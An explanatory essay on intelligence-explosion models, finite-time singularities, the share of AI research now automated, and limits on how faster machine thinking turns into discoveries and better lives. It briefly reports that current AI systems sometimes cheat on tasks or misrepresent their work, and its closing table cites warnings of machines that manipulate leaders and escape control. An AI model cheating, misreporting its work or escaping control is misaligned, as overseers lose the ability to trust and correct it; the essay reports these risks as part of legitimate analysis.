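where *k* sets the overall pace and *r* says how strongly present capability affects further progress. If *A* doubles, the rate of progress doubles when *r* = 1, less than doubles when *r* is smaller, and more than doubles when *r* is larger. With *A* = 1 at the start and *k* = 1 a year, three values of *r* give the following results.

| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
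|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | No finite value |

After a year the three columns still look alike. For *r* = 1.5 the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)², which grows without limit as *t* approaches 2 because the bracket goes to zero. The first quadrupling takes a year, the second half a year, the third a quarter, and so on, so infinitely many quadruplings fit into two years. This is a finite-time singularity. When *r* = 1, every quadrupling takes about 1.4 years, and *A* is finite at every date.

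Any *r* above 1 produces a finite-time singularity, but it may be a long way off. In these units it arrives after 1/(*r* − 1) years, which is two years for *r* = 1.5, ten for *r* = 1.1 and a hundred for *r* = 1.01.

Ord shows how economists arrive at a value for *r*. In a common model of research, progress depends on the amount of research labour *L* and on how much people have already discovered:

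d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *δ* is the productivity of researchers, *λ* measures how much extra labour helps, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As long as humans do the research, *L* does not depend on *A*. Once AI does all of it, research labour *L* equals the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, *A*. Putting this into the equation raises the exponent of *A* from 1 − *β* to 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth becomes explosive if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if the benefit of extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

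*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brings together the available estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, are among the co-authors. Ho and Whitfill had estimated the ratio of *λ* to *β* at between 1.2 and 1.9, using historical data on three subfields of AI research. If the ratio stayed there after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown.

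Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues use *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01 in their central case. With these values, a fixed number of human researchers would make progress at an almost constant rate, since the exponent is −0.01. Full automation would raise the exponent to 1.39. The difference comes entirely from *λ*, and 1.40 is a high value. It means that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps the multiple at two or less. The value makes sense if the added researchers are also better, but it is not a cautious assumption.

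The estimates are also very uncertain. One 90% range for the ratio runs from 0.727 to 2.094, with the threshold of 1 well inside it. Assuming one plausible probability distribution for such a range, Li and colleagues calculated about a 74% chance that the ratio exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait from full automation to the finite-time singularity is 17 months, with a 7% chance of waiting more than ten years.

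Computing power is another uncertainty. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and the historical figures come from a period when the computing power available for experiments grew every year. Chan and colleagues report that, on the little data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, though researchers have successfully extrapolated some results from very small ones.

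In this model, *A* measures efficiency. When *A* doubles, the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers, but they are no cleverer than before. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as a lower bound because the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, which nobody has yet modelled.

### The time each round takes

The equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. Somebody has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can contribute. The time this takes is the generation time, and Ord's main result is that whether a finite-time singularity is possible depends on it.

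He illustrates this with Solomonoff's model, the source of Chalmers's example of the chip designers. In the model, the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new chip.

| Time | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
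|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | No finite value | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |

The minimum makes no difference for most of the four years. After that, speed keeps doubling every three months, so the finite-time singularity never occurs. This is ordinary exponential growth, though extremely fast at 16-fold a year.

Ord's theorem generalises the example. *A* has a finite-time singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. The first condition allows infinitely many rounds to fit into a limited period. Generation times can shrink towards zero without meeting it. If successive rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds are finished by any given date.

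Larger gains per round cannot make a system's capability infinite in a finite time unless the rounds also get shorter. Suppose a system starts at *A* = 1 and each round adds *A*² to its capability, which takes it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. If each round lasts a year, its capability is still finite after any number of years. By contrast, the continuous equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with the same starting value, reaches infinity after one year. Even tiny gains can reach infinity in a finite time if the rounds shorten quickly enough and the gains do not add up to a finite limit.

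Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. A program can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but this is a small part of what makes AI better, and its benefits would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Chan and colleagues put the longest current training runs at three months or more. Developers can shorten generation times by repeatedly improving an existing model, but it is unclear how far that can go.

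Li and colleagues reach the same result with a different model, in which discoveries speed up research only after a fixed delay. Any delay at all prevents the finite-time singularity, but growth is still very fast. With a delay of three months and the central estimates above, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every six months, so a hundredfold improvement becomes ten-thousandfold after six months and a hundred-millionfold after a year.

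Even Kurzweil thought a finite-time singularity unlikely. Ord found that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil preferred the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA* log *A*. Its solution grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Ord describes a more likely course. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, the time between generations falls and growth speeds up, until that time reaches its minimum. Growth then becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, and levels off as capability approaches some ceiling. In this account, the intelligence explosion is the transition from one exponential to a steeper one. That is enough to be dangerous, because even if automation only made research ten times as fast, the world would have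 to absorb a decade of progress every year.

### The economists' condition

AI can speed up its own development by automating research. It can also raise economic output, and companies can spend part of the extra output on more chips and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) combines these technological and economic feedback loops in a model of the whole economy. In this model, growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

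The condition depends only on the share of income that goes to labour, how quickly returns diminish in fields such as algorithms and chip design, and the share of tasks AI performs in each sector. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives the result for the simplest case, in which AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector. The threshold is then 13% of tasks, and at 8% the economy's long-run growth rate already doubles. Tasks in chip research count several times as much as tasks in making final goods, because returns to chip research have diminished relatively slowly.

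A threshold of 13% sounds very low, and it is low largely because the model combines tasks by a rule that economists call Cobb-Douglas, under which more of one task can always make up for less of another. In a simplified version where labour is the only input and all tasks are equally important, a million times as much work on 13% of the tasks would multiply total output by about six, even if people did no more of the other 87% than before. If the tasks were like the parts of a car, output would not rise at all, because extra steering wheels are no use without the other parts.

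Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their simplest case leaves out such bottlenecks, which they consider important. The 13% figure is therefore the threshold for an economy without bottlenecks. They argue that growth can still explode with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. A task counts toward the 13% only if AI can do it in place of a worker, so that buying more computing power gets more of it done, so the figure cannot be compared directly with surveys of how many people use AI at work.

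The paper's simulation is more relevant to AI research. If AI did all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the model would reach a finite-time singularity within six years. This calculation also ignores bottlenecks. Near the threshold, the same explosive growth could take many decades to become dramatic. The paper and the review by Chan and colleagues are not wholly independent evidence, since Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote both.

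### How much AI research does AI do?

All these models assume full or extensive automation, so it matters how close that is. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development work under only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

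The tasks AI can do have also become longer. In 2023 it could do research tasks that take an expert seconds, and the best systems now do ones that take hours or days. By some tentative extrapolations, AI will be completing months-long projects by the middle of 2028. AI has occasionally beaten experts, for example by finding better solutions to a problem in AI safety research. An automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference.

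These figures show that AI does a large and fast-growing part of the work, but not how much faster AI is improving as a result. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. At 80% it would be five times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last tasks that people still do, which are probably the hardest to hand over. Code is also only one part of research, and somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

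Current systems have weaknesses that affect this calculation. They sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people have to check it. OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days. Agents' running time is an even less direct measure, because three days spent on a dead end count as much as three days that lead to a discovery.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. The first claim is easier to support than the second. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves for future work both an empirical estimate of when acceleration would sustain itself, once economic feedback is included, and a model of "research taste", the ability to choose promising projects.

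Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Such companies now employ thousands. Even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, this AI workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seventy years to grow that much.

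For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though sixteen of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student explained that even experts usually cannot tell in advance which idea will transform a field, which makes it hard to train a machine to recognise one.

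People at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Either group could be biased. The companies tend to attract believers and have investors to impress, while academics told the interviewers that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage their reputations. The sample is not evidence of how common any view is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, not chosen at random, and fewer than one in seven took part. It is more useful as a record of people's reasons and what would change their minds. Several participants said the milestone to watch was the length of the tasks AI could complete. They put it at one or two hours at the time, and thought 40-hour projects would be a sign that automation was near. Results on that measure have since moved closer to the company researchers' view, but longer tasks do not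 settle the dispute about ideas.

### How early could an observer tell?

In the table of growth rates above, *r* = 1 gave 2.7 after a year and *r* = 1.5 gave 4, when the second was halfway to its finite-time singularity. Noisy measurements would make the two easy to confuse. Li and colleagues calculated how long an observer would need to distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

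The calculation makes the observer's task as easy as possible. The observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows how often improvements arrived at the start, and knows exactly how much faster they would come if progress were accelerating. The calculation uses the central estimates above, starts at full automation, and assumes that initial progress amounts to a doubling about every four and a half months. The answer depends heavily on whether progress comes in small steps or large ones.

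| Each improvement adds | Improvements needed to tell | Growth in capability by then | Expected time until then | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 8 days |

The observer can tell whether progress is running away with most of the time before the singularity still left if progress consists of many small steps, but if it comes in a few big leaps, the evidence arrives almost too late to use. The months illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Because the model has no minimum generation time, the "time left" is measured to a finite-time singularity that would probably never happen. The contrast between small and large steps should still hold in a more realistic model, because it depends on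 how many observations arrive before growth becomes extreme.

Actual observers are much worse off. They see published papers, new models and the figures companies occasionally release, but they don't know the original rate or the size of the acceleration. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of observations is enough to detect it reliably.

Ord also points out that no measurement over a limited period can prove or exclude a finite-time singularity, because whether one occurs depends on the entire future relationship between capability and progress. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, the measure would be finite at every date, though many people would take the growth for a runaway towards infinity. Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times, which would show whether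 the loop is getting shorter and how close it is to a minimum.

People may have to act before the evidence is clear. Li and colleagues consider a response that takes twelve months to prepare and must have a 95% chance of being ready before the finite-time singularity. If progress comes in doublings, preparation has to start while the expected wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In their model, the expected wait has fallen to 4.5 months by the time AI research is fully automated, so preparation would have to begin before then.

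## Would faster thinking bring more discoveries?

The usual case for welcoming the singularity has four steps: a shortage of good thinking limits discovery, machines will make good thinking fast and cheap, discoveries will therefore multiply, and discoveries improve people's lives. Each step is plausible for some kinds of research and doubtful for others.

Vinge supported the first step by comparing people, who can test ideas in their heads, with natural selection, which cannot. With still faster minds, he thought, developments that people had expected in "a million years" would probably come within a century. But a mental test is only as good as the thinker's knowledge of the world. An engineer can reject a bad bridge design on paper because engineers have learned from earlier bridges, some of which fell down. Natural selection doesn't depend on such knowledge, because its tests take place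 in the world itself. Thinking therefore replaces many more experiments in a well-understood subject than in a poorly understood one.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman calls scientific progress the biggest driver of overall progress and says that limited intelligence and energy have long held humanity back. He writes that the rate of progress will obviously be quite different if AI lets people do a decade's research in a year or a month. That is true, but it leaves open whether AI can speed up research that much. His evidence is that some scientists say they are already two or three times as productive as before.

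In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the case more carefully. He imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

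Amodei takes a position between these, using the economic concept of marginal return, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input when everything else stays the same. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. The marginal return to intelligence is what research would gain from better thinking with the same laboratories, data and laws. Amodei lists five things that limit this return: the speed of the outside world (such as how fast cells grow), missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He still expects biology to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

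### How much of research is thinking?

Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and the rest goes on work that faster thinking cannot speed up. If machines do the thinking *k* times as fast as people, the project runs 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*k*) times as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
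| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law. When thinking is half the work, most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, and a further hundredfold increase adds little. Unless the rest of the work also gets faster, Altman's decade of research in a year requires thinking to take up at least 90% of research time, and a decade in a month requires more than 99%.

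The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model to answer Amodei's question. In the model, people do some research tasks and machines do others, and the slow tasks hold back overall progress. In his main example, the tasks combine as in Amdahl's law, and machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of research spending, roughly the actual share in rich countries. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast.

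The simple sum would give only 1.5. Jones's figure is higher because his laboratories move the money they save on machine tasks to the remaining tasks, which speeds up the work by another factor of 1.5. This second gain is real where more money makes work faster, for instance by paying for a second team, but money can't shorten a five-year follow-up of patients. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the other half consists of things like microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, the gain falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

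Jones calculates that if infinitely capable AI also took over a quarter of the tasks human researchers do now, progress could be at most 4 times as fast. If it took over 90%, progress could be 225 times as fast. The range of tasks AI takes over matters more than how well it performs them. To make progress ten times as fast, AI must take over about half of what human researchers do, however intelligent it is. Once it has taken over 80%, making research machines ten times as productive is enough.

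These results depend on how much a slow task holds up the others. Jones relies on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the typical field came close to Amdahl's law. That study compared teams with different members, so applying its findings to machines is an assumption. Jones also gives an example from his own work. His computer takes a minute to run a regression on a large data set that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much. But a computer that runs regressions does not choose the question, find the data or recognize when the answer makes no sense. AI might do all of these, so the record of earlier tools may understate its effect.

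*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) surveys other economic models that, with one exception, reach the same conclusion. Aghion and colleagues found that machines that generate ideas could in principle send growth to infinity, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold it down in practice. The exception is the model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks.

### Better experiments

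Amdahl's law assumes that the experiments stay the same, but Amodei replies that they would change. He expects intelligence to run into the other limits at first and then increasingly find ways around them.

A ten-year project might involve two years of thinking and eight experiments, each of which takes a year and depends on the result of the one before. Instant thinking would cut the project to eight years, making it only 1.25 times as fast. If the scientist was also better at choosing experiments and needed only two, the project would take two years. If the scientist then invented a method that gave each result in six months, it would take one year, which is ten times as fast as the original. Almost all of this gain comes from better thinking rather than faster thinking.

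Amodei has some evidence that better thinking would help biology this much. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, frequently on small budgets, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many of the discoveries also seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

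The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because for most of those 25 years nobody knew what the system was for. In 2007, an experiment on yogurt bacteria showed that CRISPR protects them against viruses. A cleverer biologist might have thought of the experiment ten years earlier, but would still have had to carry it out.

Amodei's other example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. Laboratories used to take months or years to determine the shape of a single protein. AlphaFold does this quickly, so it is a case of computation replacing experiments. But it learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that experimenters had measured during the previous half-century. In a field without such an archive, somebody would have to collect one first.

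Amodei is optimistic but still expects some delay. He is open to a thousand years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about a hundred years in one. A thousand years in ten averages a hundred a year, but the two opinions are compatible if progress is slow while the first rounds of experiments run, and many parallel projects then produce results at around the same time. This would require most major discoveries not to depend on one another, and he thinks they don't.

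François Chollet, who researches how to measure AI's abilities, has suggested a more basic limit. In posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, since at some point the ball is round enough. A thinker close to the bound already gets nearly everything it can from the available data, and can improve only by getting more. Particle physics may be in this position now. Amodei says that its theorists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose among them, and he doubts that superintelligent theorists would do much better. But nobody has shown how close good scientists in other fields are to the bound, and Chollet thinks that individual humans are still some way below it.

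### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Doubling the amount of thinking might also produce less than twice as many discoveries, because the easy ones have already been made. The best-known evidence is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one achieves. In the industries, products and firms it examines, the number of researchers was rising while what each one achieved was falling sharply. It estimates that the research effort behind Moore's law increased 18-fold.

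Research effort had to grow by roughly 7% a year, or 18-fold over about four decades, just to keep chip density doubling every two years. Suppose that AI suddenly made research effort ten times as large, and that effort then stayed constant. Chip density would at first grow ten times as fast as before. Growth would then slow as the easier improvements were used up, to five times the old pace after a year and a half and back to the old pace after about 13 years. By then chip density would have doubled about 16 times, instead of six or seven times at the old pace. The acceleration would be temporary, but it would still matter a great deal.

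Research effort would have to keep growing to sustain the faster pace, and a growing supply of artificial researchers might provide that growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that automated research could raise output in all fields by far more than the increasing difficulty of research reduces it, so the difficulty might slow progress only slightly. It leaves open whether this difficulty is already slowing AI research.

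Some economists deny that ideas have become harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found that companies get more patents per unit of research spending than before. Growth in a company's patents is also still associated with growth in its productivity, about as strongly as it was four decades ago. The decline is in the productivity growth that patents don't explain. If they are right, research works as well as ever, and something else is slowing the economy. More discoveries would then help, but they would not fix the cause of the slowdown.

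Their conclusion depends on patents being a fair measure of ideas, but a company can patent smaller ideas or split one idea into several patents. Scientific papers have the same problem. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) discusses what Kapoor and Narayanan call the "production-progress gap", in which the number of publications has grown by orders of magnitude over the past century while measures of disruption, breakthrough and recognition have stayed flat. AI that helps people write papers faster will widen this gap unless it also removes whatever is holding back breakthroughs. In experiments on writing and coding tasks, AI clearly makes people more productive, but it helps the less skilled most, and they are not usually the people who make breakthroughs.

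AI can now produce research papers with little effort, but one comparison suggests that it still lacks good ideas. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared 912 economics papers written by AI with papers by human economists. Only 7 of the AI papers beat the median human paper on both the quality of the idea and the quality of the execution. If the AI papers had been as good as the human ones, and the two qualities were unrelated, about a quarter would have done so. Weak ideas accounted for about 71% of the gap, and weak execution for the rest. The result dates from April 2026, so the gap may already be smaller. It may also not apply to fields with faster feedback, since in economics nobody can quickly tell a model whether its idea was good.

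### Where an answer is quick to check

Faster thinking should help mathematics most. A proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, and a computer can check it line by line if it is in a formal language. A machine can therefore try an approach, find that it fails and try another without waiting for anything outside the computer. Jones says that thinking is nearly the whole job in pure mathematics and software design, and that a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in both.

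The results of 2026 support his view. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Klainerman (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the work took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts, including work on three other Millennium problems, among them the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November.

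Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. He says AI needed 88 hours to solve one Millennium problem. Thinking of this quality is fast but still expensive, at many millions of dollars for a single problem. Altman expects the price of machine intelligence to fall towards the price of the electricity it uses.

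In a post quoted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. He thinks the singularity has begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still unloads his own dishwasher.

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, accepts many of the results but denies that they make mathematicians obsolete. He argues that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that inventing concepts is the more creative part. His best example is the equation of the fifth degree. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then explained why, by connecting the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have more or less forgotten Abel's original proof, but Galois's idea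 transformed algebra. A machine that searches through huge numbers of cases might produce many proofs like Abel's without ever producing a theory like Galois's.

Klainerman also argues that current systems improve by scoring well on objectives that people set, and that nobody can write down an objective that would lead a machine to a new theory such as calculus or evolution. But natural selection had no such objective either, and it still produced people who discovered both. Klainerman has a stronger point when he says that solving old problems is not evidence of an ability to invent new concepts, though that evidence may come. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as at proofs. Klainerman called the prediction irresponsible, partly because of its effect on young mathematicians.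 That effect is a reason to be careful about making the prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false.

Weather forecasting lies between mathematics and medicine. Forecasters learn within days whether they predicted a hurricane's path correctly, and they can test a new method immediately on decades of past storms. But they cannot prove a forecast correct in advance, or produce more hurricanes to fill gaps in the data. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If the errors double every two days, halving the initial error adds two days of useful forecast, and this takes better measurements as well as better thinking. Amodei concedes that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today. It could improve forecasts within that limit much more, because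 present methods don't use all the available information.

Medicine is the hardest of these cases, because experiments on animals can take months and trials on people often take years. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth having.

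The statistics support him. Suppose a trial compares patients who take a drug with patients who do not, and *d* is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation among patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual standard, each group needs about 16/*d*² patients. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a drug four times as effective needs only 25, so finding and treating enough patients is far quicker.

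However, a stronger drug does not make the symptoms of a slow disease appear sooner. Amodei points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months and, in his view, could have approved in about two. But infections were so common in 2020 that the trials soon had enough cases to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups. An equally good vaccine against a rare disease would need a much larger or longer trial.

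The problem is greatest for Amodei's boldest prediction, that the human lifespan might double to about 150 years. Nobody could observe such a lifespan within ten years, so researchers would have to rely on biomarkers, measurements in the body that change early and predict how long someone will live. Amodei says that reliable biomarkers may be what the field needs most. To show that a biomarker is reliable, researchers have to follow people until they grow old, at least once, or find old records and stored samples that can substitute for this. In support of his prediction, he notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. As he admits, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, which is a different task from slowing ageing.

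This difficulty is less serious for his other predictions, which include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and preventing Alzheimer's disease. He allows about a year to test a drug that works really well, so a decade has room for several rounds of testing. A year is reasonable for an infection that a drug clears in a week, but much less so for Alzheimer's, where a prevention trial has to start with healthy people and wait for some of them to fall ill.

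### From discoveries to better lives

The last step of the argument is that discoveries improve lives. The economist John Quiggin offered a test of one version of it in *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper and asked how much more of it people would want. He reposted the review in October 2026, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, because he found that it already contained the analysis economists now needed.

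Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage increase in how much people buy when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of computing falls to a hundredth of its current level and the elasticity stays constant.

| Elasticity of demand | Computing used | Total spending on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | One tenth |
| 1 | 100 times as much | Unchanged |
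| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 10 times as much |

In the first case, people do much the same things as before, only faster and at almost no cost. Computing becomes a smaller share of the economy, and the rest of the economy continues at its own pace. In the third case, computing takes over one activity after another, as it did with photography and music, and those activities then improve as fast as computers do. Quiggin's example is communications, where the rate of technical progress rose from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990 as signals became digital.

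The sector's size determines how much its progress adds to everyone's income. An industry that takes 5% of spending and becomes 20% more productive each year adds about one percentage point to economic growth. If its share falls to 0.5%, the same rate of progress adds a tenth of a point. Only an elasticity very close to 1 would keep growth near its usual 3% or so. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because a value slightly to either side eventually leads to stagnation or explosive growth. In 2005 he judged that the elasticity was a little above 1 and that the singularity was still best treated as science fiction, but he would not rule out very rapid growth.

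Quiggin (2026) applied the test to AI in a new introduction, dated 29 November, to *The singularity and the knife-edge*. If superintelligent agents arrive, he writes, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise it will transform a few activities, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible now, because spending on AI seems to have levelled off while the price falls, but he thinks nobody can tell for sure. The second outcome would still bring society large benefits, though most of the money now going into data centres would be lost.

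Quiggin's test predicts growth and investors' returns well, but is much worse at predicting how well people live, because what people spend on something is a poor guide to what it is worth to them. A course of penicillin, for example, costs very little and may save a life. If AI found a cheap cure for a common cancer, total spending on cancer treatment might well fall, and Quiggin's measure would count this as a shrinking sector. A singularity could therefore be very good for patients even if it disappointed shareholders.

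Quiggin's review contains a better reason for doubt. He had waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to reach Australia from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship. He observed that anyone who works with computers has lived through extraordinary progress, while the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier. One reader replied that publishing contracts had caused the delay, and that with different ones Quiggin could have downloaded the book at once. That may be right, but it does not support the case for faster discovery, since the technology already existed and the law kept him from using it.

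Amodei lists such obstacles among the human constraints. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. In his view, medicine has a better record because doctors generally use new drugs once regulators approve them.

Discoveries have greatly reduced infant mortality, but the gains have come unevenly. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, deBoer reports that about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900. The figure was about 30 by 1950 and about 20 by 1970, and it is now a little under 6. Some 80 of the 94 deaths avoided per 1,000 births were therefore avoided by 1970, through sanitation, antibiotics, pasteurised milk and hospital births, before computers could have contributed much. Over the past thirty years, which brought the internet and the sequencing of the human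 genome, the figure fell by about two.

deBoer takes this as evidence that the digital age has achieved little that matters. But a rate that has already fallen from 100 to 6 can fall by only 6 more, whatever anyone discovers, so the slowdown partly measures earlier success. Cancer and Alzheimer's disease still cause enormous suffering, and for many patients no good treatment exists at any price. Faster discovery could do a great deal for them. It would do much less where the remedy is clean water or a vaccine that has existed for fifty years, and what is missing is somebody to pay for it and bring it.

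## How are the benefits weighed against the dangers?

Most writers who expect great discoveries from superintelligence also expect great dangers. They usually list the benefits, then the dangers, and then call for care. Good (1959) argued this way in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, six years before his better-known paper, and Chalmers did the same when he introduced the subject to philosophers. Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek brought the argument to newspaper readers in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), an article prompted by a film about a superintelligence.

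| Writer | Goods | Evils | Call for care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | "Utopia", in which nobody needs to work | "The extermination of the human race" | Give the machines the aim of serving people |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Cures for all known diseases, an end to poverty, extraordinary scientific advances | Human extinction, an arms race of warring machines, the power to destroy the planet | Think about what forms a singularity might take and how to influence it |
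| Hawking and his co-authors, 2014 | An end to war, disease and poverty | Machines that manipulate leaders, invent incomprehensible weapons and escape control | Do far more research on avoiding the risks |

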